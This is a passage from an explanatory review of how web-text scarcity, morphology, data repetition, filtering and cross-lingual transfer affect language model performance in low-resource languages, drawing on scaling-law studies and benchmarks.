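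These errors weaken some of the evidence that models can do badly in a language with plenty of text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) cites Russian, which is second only to English in Common Crawl but scored about 10 points lower than English on MGSM. Errors in the questions probably explain part of that gap, since the corrections by Peter and colleagues cut Gemma-3-27B's Russian gap from 6.0 points to 3.2.

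MMLU-ProX has a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, other models checked them, and native speakers rated a sample in 15 languages for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. Korean scored 4.90, Wolof 4.14 and Yoruba 4.06. The translations were worst in languages with little text, which makes the effect of scarcity look larger than it is. Tests in a single language also have faults. In *Jais 3*, the Jais Team (2026) threw out 5.3% of the questions in its Arabic tests.

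None of this fully explains the largest gaps. Llama-3.3-70B scores 65.7% in English and 31.6% in Yoruba, and unanswerable questions would not cause a drop that large even if they made up a tenth of the Yoruba set.

### Script, tokens and word structure

Languages with little web text often differ from English in other ways, and those differences could be the real cause of their low scores.

Script doesn't seem to be a major obstacle for strong models. On MMLU-ProX, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 80.7% in English and almost as high in three languages with non-Latin scripts (78.7% in Hindi, 77.9% in Telugu and 77.1% in Thai). It scored only 49.3% in Yoruba and 46.4% in Zulu, which use the Latin alphabet.

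The number of tokens also cannot explain the differences among African languages. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), Qwen 3's tokenizer needs 2.0 times as many tokens for Swahili as for English, and 1.7 times as many for Wolof. Although Wolof needs fewer tokens than Swahili, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 26.6% in Wolof and 56.3% in Swahili.

Language family could matter too, because related languages share vocabulary and history. Burkert and colleagues found that the correlation between web share and translation score was 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages, which run from German to Assamese, and 0.84 among the other 19. So the pattern isn't just a contrast between European languages and the rest.

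Word structure is harder to rule out as an explanation. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, build long words from a chain of parts that typically each carry one piece of grammatical information. Fusional languages, such as English and Polish, tend to combine several pieces in one ending. Models predict agglutinative languages less well, but these languages also tend to have less text.

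Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They first compared 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. The training sets had matching numbers of tokens, from one million to one billion. The agglutinative languages still had higher perplexity, so the number of tokens alone could not explain the gap.

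The tokenizers cut words in the right place, between the stem and its ending, more often in agglutinative languages (66.3% of the time) than in fusional ones (53.3%). Agglutinative texts took 3.5% more tokens, but a language's token count had no clear relation to its perplexity.

Finally, Arnett and Bergen examined the Goldfish models, whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium, the extra bytes it needs for the same content. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that the gap comes from how much text a model effectively gets, and that no language is harder to learn because of how it builds words.

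Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, reject this conclusion. A p-value of 0.077 means that a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 13 tries if there were no real difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. The Goldfish models also had different tokenizers, larger vocabularies and a different selection of languages from the earlier ones, and any of these could have shrunk the gap. And perplexity isn't comparable across languages, even when the texts mean the same thing. For example, "Can you play chess?" and "Do you know how to play chess?" both translate the same Spanish question, but one may be easier for a model to predict.

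Poelman and colleagues propose that what matters is how many different tokens can follow a given token inside a word. In proceedings of the European Parliament, they count an average of 7.1 for Finnish and 2.1 for English. They have not shown that a higher count makes models worse.

Their criticism seems right, because the Goldfish comparison doesn't isolate the amount of text. But the effect of word structure on general ability looks small in strong models. Hungarian is agglutinative and Czech is fusional, and on MMLU-ProX the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 79.8% in Hungarian and 80.5% in Czech. Llama-3.3-70B had a larger gap, with 59.7% in Hungarian and 63.8% in Czech, though its training data may also have had different amounts of text in the two languages.

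### Wealth and developers' attention

Income is the factor these studies do least to separate from web share. Mahler notes for the World Bank that the languages of wealthy countries are well represented online, while those of poorer countries are not. Wealthy countries also have more linguists, dictionaries and digitised archives, and more customers who will pay for a chatbot. A correlation between web share and model performance therefore includes the effects of all these advantages.

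The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 80.6% in Afrikaans and 46.4% in Zulu. Both are South African languages, so national income can't be the whole explanation for differences between languages. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web text either, because Afrikaans speakers are richer on average and Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch.

Developers also choose which languages to work on. Korean and Arabic have smaller shares of Common Crawl than Czech and Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues put them in their top group, above the other two, because every major AI company trains and tests its models specifically for them. Some companies exclude data for certain small languages. A low score in such a language may reflect a decision not to use the available text, and a national developer could choose to use it.

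## What happens when a language's text runs out?

Suppose a developer has collected 100 billion tokens of a language, a little less than the Czech text in HPLT 3.0, and can find no more. The developer could train the model on all the text only once, train a smaller, cheaper model, or train on the same text again. Researchers call each complete pass through the text an epoch.

Rereading helps because a model doesn't learn everything from a page in one pass. After too many readings it overfits, which means it memorises those pages and gets worse at predicting others. Developers watch for this by testing the model on text held back from training, and can stop training when the loss on that text starts to rise.

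### The 2023 formula

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens to find out how fast repeated text loses its value. They kept the form of the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues but replaced D, the number of training tokens, with effective data:

D′ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

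U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first reading. The fitted constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. The first few repeats count almost as much as fresh text. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero, so D′ cannot exceed U · (1 + R*).

The 2023 fit put R* at about 15.4. For the 100 billion tokens, this gives:

1. Four readings (R = 3) are worth 373 billion fresh tokens, or 93% of the 400 billion that the model processes.
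2. Forty readings (R = 39) are worth 1.52 trillion, although the model processes 4 trillion. The fortieth reading adds only about 8 billion.
3. The ceiling is 1.64 trillion, however often the model reads the text.

In the corrected scaling law from the first section, reading all the Czech text four times instead of once cuts the text penalty from 0.197 to 0.122. Forty readings cut it to 0.073, still well above the 0.028 for 20 trillion fresh tokens. Basque has 3.2 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0, and rereading them can lower its penalty only to 0.25, which is worse than reading all the Czech text once.

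The constant is uncertain. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to their own runs and again to the 2023 runs, including runs with heavily repeated data that the original analysis had left out. For 100 billion tokens, the results differ little when the text is read four times but a lot when it is read forty times.

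| Fit | R* | Worth of 4 readings | Worth of 40 readings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues' runs | 7.8 | 349 billion | 0.87 trillion | 0.88 trillion |
| Original 2023 fit | 15.4 | 373 billion | 1.52 trillion | 1.64 trillion |
| 2023 runs, refitted | 38.7 | 389 billion | 2.56 trillion | 3.97 trillion |

### When rereading does harm

The formula also can't describe overfitting, because effective data never falls as the number of readings rises. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs, and found that loss did rise after too much repetition. Hindi and Swahili show a similar rise in ATLAS, a study of multilingual training. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens as fresh but add a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest version is:

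P · R · N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The harm grows with every repeat, and it grows faster when the model is large relative to the stock of text. With the paper's constants, the predicted losses for 100 billion unique tokens are as follows.

| Readings | Model with 5 billion parameters | Model with 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
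| 40 | 2.17 | 2.87 |

Four readings improve only the small model, but the large model is still better after one reading. So training a smaller model saves money but doesn't make up for the missing text. The bottom row is far outside the range of the experiments. A four-constant version of the penalty, which fits the experiments better, gives the small model a loss of 2.79 after forty readings instead of 2.17.

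Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models that each formula favours. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Their own formula gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 epochs, which reached 17.7. The plain scaling law gave the worst results. Doubling the computation under that law raised perplexity from 19.0 to 20.4, because training went through the text ten times.

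This reverses the 2023 advice to use spare computing power on smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to constants borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. The borrowed constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 team's own single-epoch runs, while constants refitted to those runs explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the 2023 formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

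Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly by comparing each repeated run with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A second epoch, or pass through the text, was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. With the stock of text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

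The order of repetition also matters. Training on one portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same number of repetitions across training.

These measurements support the old rule of thumb that reading the text about four times is safe, at least if the model isn't very large for its text. The best model size is less settled. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, a much smaller model than the one that did best for Lovelace and colleagues. But Chai and Xiong's main experiments used at most 361 million parameters and at least 5 training tokens per parameter. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had only 0.7 tokens per parameter, so their fit doesn't cover it.

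Developers can repeat scarce text more often if they mix it with plentiful text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models on English mixed with between 50 million and 1 billion tokens of German, in a study of more than 2,000 runs. The best number of passes through the German text rose to between 15 and 20 as training got longer, and experiments with French and Swahili gave consistent results. The researchers think the fresh English keeps the model from memorising the German.

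When German was mixed with other training text, larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower German loss. The best share of German fell as models grew. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5% of the training text for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

### Getting more from the same text

Computing power can replace some of the missing text if developers change how they train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text to find how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. With standard settings, the loss was 3.75 at the best choice of model size and number of epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

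The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by shrinking all the model's parameters slightly at every training step. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

The second was an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, with different starting values and reading orders, and averaged their predictions. They estimated a limit of 3.17 for infinitely many, infinitely large models. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that limit.

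In practice, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text, and five such models together did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. The standard recipe already repeats the same text during training, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition.

Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but training a single model on an ensemble's output can avoid this. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

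They also tried continual pretraining, which is closer to what many national developers do. They trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the collection averaged 39.2%. The comparison favors the ensemble because the larger run used older settings. Better settings and repeated passes over the text had raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and better settings would probably have helped the larger run too.

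Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the harm from repetition by about 70% but raises the loss when a model trains on its text only once. It therefore suits a developer who has little text and plenty of computing power. With 250 million unique tokens and the most computing power the researchers tried for that amount of text, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

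Other researchers have changed the training task. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, whereas ordinary models only predict the next token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion models get more out of repeated text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues reproduced the advantage with 100 million unique tokens, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When they used strong weight decay for both, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so this doesn't prove that the ordinary model is better, but most of the reported advantage seems to have come from poor settings for the ordinary models.

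Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues had an ordinary model predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once with some earlier tokens hidden. They estimate that this had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

### Filtering a small stock

Quality filters make a shortage worse. FineWeb2's filters keep roughly a quarter to a half of a language's text, by the estimate in the second section, and some English filters are much stricter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied standard filters to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. One common set of rules left 13%. Removing duplicates and scoring the remaining pages for quality left 2.1%.

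They then trained models on the unfiltered sample and on five filtered versions, repeating each as often as was useful. For a tiny model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions worked better than the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions. Even adding pages with their words in random order improved the larger models after enough training, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

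The tests were in English, but only 28% of the sample passed the English filter, so some of the benefit may have come from other languages rather than from bad English pages. Mohri and colleagues also accept that some text could do harm, such as false statements that look like good writing, though they didn't find much of it in Common Crawl. Bad machine translations in a small language may be closer to this harmful kind of text.

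Sedova and colleagues got a similar result when they ranked English pages by quality. The best 1% contained 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, a model using the best 10% had a loss of 2.33, while one that had to keep repeating the best 1% had a loss of 2.80. Early in training, however, a model using the best 5% did better than the one using the best 10%.

Two other studies favour strict filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) recommends filtering German text strictly and training on the selected text for several epochs. Its experiments used models of up to 1 billion parameters and at most 200 billion training tokens. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that when computing power is limited, repeating good English text can work better than using a larger, lower-quality collection. German and English have so much web text that even a strict selection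 is large.

Under the 2023 formula, the choice depends on computing power. Suppose a strict filter keeps the best 10 billion of the 100 billion tokens.

- With enough computing power for 100 billion training tokens, the model can read everything once or the best tenth ten times. Those ten readings are worth 78 billion fresh tokens of good text. The filter pays off if a good token teaches the model at least 1.3 times as much as an average one.
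- With enough for a trillion, reading everything ten times is worth 781 billion fresh tokens, while reading the best tenth 100 times is worth only 164 billion. A good token would then have to teach 4.8 times as much, and probably more, because the formula ignores overfitting.

Developers should therefore filter strictly if they have little computing power or are working in a language with plenty of text. Keeping lower-quality text is better when the alternative is training on the good text dozens of times. Developers can also have a model rewrite low-quality pages, but synthetic text has separate problems.

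### How far these results apply

Most of these experiments used English and small models. Kim and colleagues worked with at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, and Xu and colleagues with at most 400 million. Those amounts are close to what a Basque developer has, so the results may be a fair guide for Basque in the amount of text, if not in model size. Czech has about 80 times as much text as Kim and colleagues' largest dataset. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their fitted exponents hold for frontier models.

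The formulas also predict loss, and a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons, a model with slightly better perplexity (18.65 against 18.95) did slightly worse on average across 19 tasks. Hiding tokens lowered the loss of Xu and colleagues' largest model by only 0.03 but raised its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 10.2 points. Its scores on two of the eight tests didn't improve.

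These tests are in English and mostly measure general ability, so they can't show whether repeating Polish text in training teaches a model to inflect Polish nouns. Local knowledge is even harder to detect from the loss. Repetition may help a model memorize a tax deadline that appears in the text, but a single date among billions of tokens has almost no effect on the average loss.

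## How far can text in other languages stand in?

Text in other languages can make up for part of a shortage, but it usually takes much more of it to match the benefit of text in the language itself. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) found that for very small models with only a million tokens of a language, adding 100 million tokens of similar languages helped about as much as adding 330,000 tokens of the language itself. Foreign text probably improves general ability more than this result suggests, because most studies measure its value by loss, which can miss the benefit.

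### The effective-data formula

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran the largest public study of how languages affect each other in training. It comprises 774 training runs on text from MADLAD-400, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and tests in 48 languages. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, the researchers replaced D in the scaling law with effective data, but they counted foreign text as well:

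D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i · S(D_i) + τ_other · S(D_other)

- S(D_t) is the text in the target language, the one the developer cares about. The function S discounts repeated readings in much the same way as the 2023 formula.
- Σ τ_i · S(D_i) is the text in a few chosen helper languages, each with its own weight τ_i. A weight of 0.1 means that ten tokens of the helper are worth one token of the target language. A negative weight means that the helper does harm.
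- τ_other · S(D_other) is all the remaining text, which shares a single weight.

Suppose a developer has the 3.2 billion Basque tokens in HPLT 3.0 and adds 100 billion tokens of Spanish and 500 billion of other languages. If Spanish had a weight of 0.05 and the rest a weight of 0.01 (both invented for this example), each would add 5 billion effective tokens, for a total of 13.2 billion. In the corrected scaling law, the text penalty would fall from 0.70 to 0.41. This is a large improvement, but adding 10 billion Basque tokens would lower the penalty as much as the 600 billion tokens in other languages.

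Longpre and colleagues estimated the weights from their training runs. They got better results when they gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target language in the training mixtures, rather than to the languages they expected to help most.

They then tested the formula on mixtures they had not used for fitting and scored its predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When the formula counted only the target language's own text, R² was 0.64. Adding all other text with a single weight raised it only to 0.66, while separate weights for three languages raised it to 0.82. So the choice of foreign languages matters a good deal, not just the amount of text.

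### A score for each pair of languages

To compare helpers, Longpre and colleagues defined a bilingual transfer score. They trained one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. They trained another on equal amounts of the target language and a helper, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the target language. Their formula simplifies to:

score = 2 − d_bi / d_mono

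Here d_mono is the 42 billion tokens and d_bi is the bilingual model's total. The table uses hypothetical figures to show three possible outcomes for Portuguese with Spanish as the helper.

| Total tokens needed | Portuguese tokens in the total | Score | Effect of the Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.5 | Saves 10.5 billion Portuguese tokens |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 | None |
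| 105 billion | 52.5 billion | −0.5 | Costs 10.5 billion Portuguese tokens |

In the top row, 31.5 billion Spanish tokens replace 10.5 billion Portuguese ones, so each is worth a third of a Portuguese token.

The score suits a developer who has plenty of text and wants to save computing power. Once the text runs out, the choice is between repeating it and adding text in another language. Training on 42 billion tokens of Basque would mean going through the HPLT collection 13 times, and even text in a helper language with a negative score may be better than another repetition.

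Longpre and colleagues describe the scores in their chart of language pairs as normalised but give no formula. In their appendix they explain only how they normalised the inputs to a prediction model. Readers can therefore use the scores to rank helper languages, but can't safely convert them into token counts like those in the table above.

Most of the scores are predictions. The researchers directly measured between 80 and 90 of the 1,444 language pairs, all among ten languages with a fair amount of text, such as English, Russian, Japanese and Hindi. For the rest, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time, recorded how its loss changed in the others, and predicted the score from that. The predictions were good on measured pairs held back for checking (R² = 0.85), but none of those pairs involved a language with as little text as Pashto.

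### Which languages help

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. In Google's summary of the study, also titled *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) attribute this to the quality, variety and amount of web text in these three languages. Hebrew came next, with 11, which is harder to explain. It wasn't among the ten languages with direct measurements, so the result could come from the prediction method. Other results are what a linguist would expect, such as Swedish and German helping Norwegian most, and Indonesian helping Malay.

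Pairs of languages with the same script scored higher on average (−0.23) than pairs with different scripts (−0.39). Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less. Longpre and colleagues conclude that languages help each other mainly by sharing pieces of words. Chang and colleagues concluded otherwise. In their small models, similarity in sentence structure explained 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding shared vocabulary and geographic closeness raised this only to 26.4%. Related languages tend to be similar in all these ways, so the causes are hard to separate.

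Both script averages are negative, so two languages typically interfere with each other at this model size and amount of text. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. In larger models, scores for harmful pairs such as English and Chinese moved towards zero, and scores for helpful pairs rose slightly. Scores were also better after fewer training tokens, which is encouraging for developers with little text.

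How much text in one language helps a model learn another barely predicts the benefit in the reverse direction. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi differ greatly by direction. A country therefore can't assume that text in a neighbour's language will help with its own just because the neighbour benefits from text in the country's language.

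### The curse of multilinguality

The curse of multilinguality arises because languages compete for a model's fixed number of parameters. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues named it in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They trained models of one size on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially in languages with little text such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, scores fell in all languages, and average accuracy with 100 languages was 67.7%, compared with 71.8% with 7.

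Making the model larger helped. A larger model with 30 languages matched the original with 7. An even larger model with 100 languages still performed worse, partly because all 100 shared a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

Chang and colleagues measured how adding text in other languages affects a model's performance in a target language, using more than 10,000 models covering 252 languages. For each target language, they added equal amounts of text from ten others, then worked out how much target-language text alone would have given the same result. With a million tokens of target-language text, the best additions had the same effect as adding 33% more of it if the other languages were similar and 22% more if they were not. With a billion tokens, adding a billion from other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target-language text in their largest models and 88% in their smallest.

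These results look bad for multilingual training, but the largest of the models had only 45 million parameters. Chang and colleagues themselves suspected that the models had simply run out of room. Longpre and colleagues later tested this with models up to 8 billion parameters and between 4 and 50 languages, and fitted this law:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D_t^β

K is the number of languages, and L∞ corresponds to E in the ordinary scaling law. With one language, the formula reduces to that law. The exponent φ shows how fast the penalty for limited model size grows as developers add languages, and ψ does the same for the penalty for limited text.

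The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so doubling the number of languages raises the size penalty by about 8% and lowers the text penalty by about 3%. The curse of multilinguality is therefore mild in models of this size, and each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model is also trained on others.

Longpre and colleagues used this law to calculate how to add languages with the least compute without making the model worse in any of them. Serving four times as many languages takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. For example, a developer might have a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in each of five languages. To serve 20 languages equally well, the developer would need 14 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, or about 68 billion per language. Czech would need about a third less text than before, but training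 would take 3.8 times as much compute.

The saving is an average over languages sampled in equal amounts, and the fit doesn't account for repeated text. The 50-language mixture includes Ewe and Bambara as well as English and German, so equal shares require repeating the text in some languages many times. The result is also different for a developer who can't afford a larger model, because adding languages raised the loss when model size and the amount of text were fixed.

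### Do only related languages matter?

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a simpler rule. They trained more than 100 models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages in five groups. They concluded that the loss for a group depends on the group's own share of the training text and hardly at all on what fills the rest:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) · p^(−γ)

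D is the total training text and p is the group's share of it. At the fitted values of γ, halving a group's share raises its loss by about 5% for the Germanic languages and 10% for the Indian languages.

Their main evidence was an experiment that kept Romance languages, such as Spanish and French, at a fixed share of the text and varied how much of the rest was Germanic or Slavic. Loss on the Romance languages barely changed. But this shows only that Germanic and Slavic text help with Romance languages about equally, since swapping one for the other would change nothing if both helped by the same amount.

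Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, ran a comparable test with less similar helper languages. They trained two models on text that was half Chinese, with nearly all the rest in Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. The three languages belong to different families, so the rule from He and colleagues predicts the same Chinese loss for both models. The loss was clearly lower with Japanese, which shares many written words with Chinese.

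Cao and colleagues measured such effects with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who produce something together. It averages the drop in loss when a language joins each possible combination of the others. A language's own text always received by far the most credit. The pattern among the other languages was almost the same in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters.

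They also used their law and several others to choose mixtures of ten languages, then trained a small model on each mixture. The table shows each model's total loss across the ten languages, so lower is better.

| How the mixture was chosen | Total loss |
|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 24.11 |
| Equal shares | 24.44 |
| Law of He and colleagues | 24.75 |
| ATLAS | 25.35 |
| Shares in Common Crawl | 25.49 |

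The researchers developed the winning method themselves and tested only one small model size. Still, giving languages equal shares worked better than using the ATLAS mixture, which is a reason not to copy the ATLAS weights directly. Matching the web's proportions did worst of these options. A developer can give a language a much larger share of the training data than it has of the web, as long as there is enough text to avoid heavy repetition.

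Mostly English text did better on a different measure, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. When Cao and colleagues compared mixtures of five European languages, one with 95.7% English had the best average score, 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares. This is only weak evidence that English text teaches common sense that carries over to other languages, because the lead is small, guessing gives 25%, and the average includes English itself.

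### Evidence that adding languages does little harm

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found little sign of the curse of multilinguality, in which training a model on more languages makes it worse at each one. They tested models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, they could raise the English share to about 40% before the loss in 29 other languages clearly grew. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, even 135 billion English tokens did not noticeably harm performance in those languages.

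They brought no noticeable improvement either, at least in the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment at a fixed total, in which 40 billion tokens of English seemed to replace the same amount of other text with almost no increase in loss. Perhaps the average loss was not very sensitive to either change.

Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400, keeping English at 40% of the text. When the other languages had their natural shares of the web collection, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave small languages extra weight, the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute these increases to the poor quality of much text in small languages and the limited capacity of the models.

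The stable result at natural shares makes sense, since languages far down the list have so little text that they make up hardly any of the training data. In the ATLAS experiments, by contrast, each new language took as large a share as English. The two studies are compatible, because a model with billions of parameters can add small languages with little loss in quality, but giving all languages equal shares requires a bigger model.

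For Slavic languages and languages written in Cyrillic, Foroutan and colleagues compared English and Russian as the main supporting language. The two worked about equally well until the supporting language made up half of the training text. At 60% or more, when the other languages had little text of their own, Russian worked slightly better. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss. Ukraine or Bulgaria would therefore do well to use both a large collection of English text and text in a closely related language.

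### Adapting a model or starting afresh

Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model from scratch with adapting an existing one, using models with 2 billion parameters. They trained the first only on the target language. The second had already been trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages before they trained it further on the target language alone.

The adapted model performed better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Below that range, adapting is the better choice. The researchers could not explain why languages differed. HPLT 3.0 has 126 billion tokens of Czech and 584 billion of French, so by this rule a developer training on all the data once should adapt an existing model for Czech but could train a new one for French.

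The crossover comes later for larger models. The computation needed to reach it grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.65. Since computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens needed grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.65. A model with 20 billion parameters would reach the crossover at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 trillion tokens, which is more than even the French collection contains. This estimate extrapolates from experiments that stopped at 8 billion parameters.

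The crossover should come later with a better starting model. The one used here was trained on a trillion tokens, while developers now train models on 20 trillion or more. The rule also counts repeated tokens as if they were new. Training on the Czech collection four times would come to 504 billion tokens, enough to pass the crossover for the small model, though repeated text helps a little less than new text.

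The comparison measures loss in one language, and the new model was trained only on that language. It might predict Czech well and still be poor at physics or programming, because much of the useful text on those subjects is in English. A developer could also train a model from scratch on a mixture of languages, which the comparison doesn't cover.

### What goes missing without English

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) examines what English contributes when developers adapt a model to another language. The researchers continued pretraining several models on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, either alone or mixed with 20% English. The table shows average scores on Basque multiple-choice tests of trivia, language proficiency, exam questions and reading.

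| Starting model | Before | Basque and English | Basque only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 27.4 | 34.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 29.5 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 42.2 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42.3 | 55.8 | 54.8 |

Every model scored higher on the tests when its training data included English, although the versions trained with and without English predicted Basque text about equally well. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Basque perplexity was 2.82 with English and 2.79 without it. A developer who checked only perplexity would have thought English made no difference, but leaving it out lowered test scores by seven points.

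The missing ability was in-context learning, or working out a task from examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues tested this with puzzles that need no particular language. For example, a prompt shows three lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and then a fourth list whose largest number the model must give. The smaller Llama 2 solved 44.7% of the puzzles before the extra training and 43.4% after training on Basque and English. When it trained on Basque alone, its score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20.1%. The model could still predict Basque, but it was much worse at following the format of a test.

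English was needed mainly at the start. Including it in only the first tenth of training gave the smaller Llama 2 a score of 35.1 on the Basque tests, slightly better than including it throughout. Training without English, while repeatedly averaging the model's parameters with their earlier values to keep them from changing too fast, gave 34.9. In both cases the benefit came from preserving skills the model already had, since the second method included no English from which the model could learn anything new.

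Averaging may not be enough for mathematics. On school mathematics problems in Basque, the smaller Llama 2 scored 2.4% before adaptation, 9.6% after training with English throughout, 5.6% with averaging and 1.9% with Basque alone. These are low scores from an old model, but their order suggests that English text helps general ability in a way that averaging can't fully replace. The results in Arabic and Indonesian were similar but smaller, and the models for those languages lost some of their puzzle-solving skill even with English.

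Llama 3.1, which already had some ability in Basque, gained only about one point from the English. Newer models with better coverage of a language may therefore need less protection. The order of languages also seems to matter less when developers train a model from scratch. Foroutan and colleagues introduced English first and other languages later, and the final loss in the other languages was about the same.

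The Basque results suggest that the studies of loss described above may miss some of the benefit of English text, because English could help a model in ways that don't show up in its Basque loss. This may be a problem mainly when adapting an existing model. In models that Cao and colleagues trained from scratch, lower loss in a language correlated closely with better scores on three tests of language understanding and common sense.

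### Do languages share concepts inside a model?

Cross-lingual transfer would be easy to explain if a model stored an idea once and used it in every language. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which it changes step by step as it processes the text. Researchers can compare these representations between languages. Conneau and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found that versions of Google's BERT developed similar representations even though each was trained on a different language. Conneau and colleagues think this similarity partly explains why a single model can learn many languages without training data that shows which words are translations of each other.

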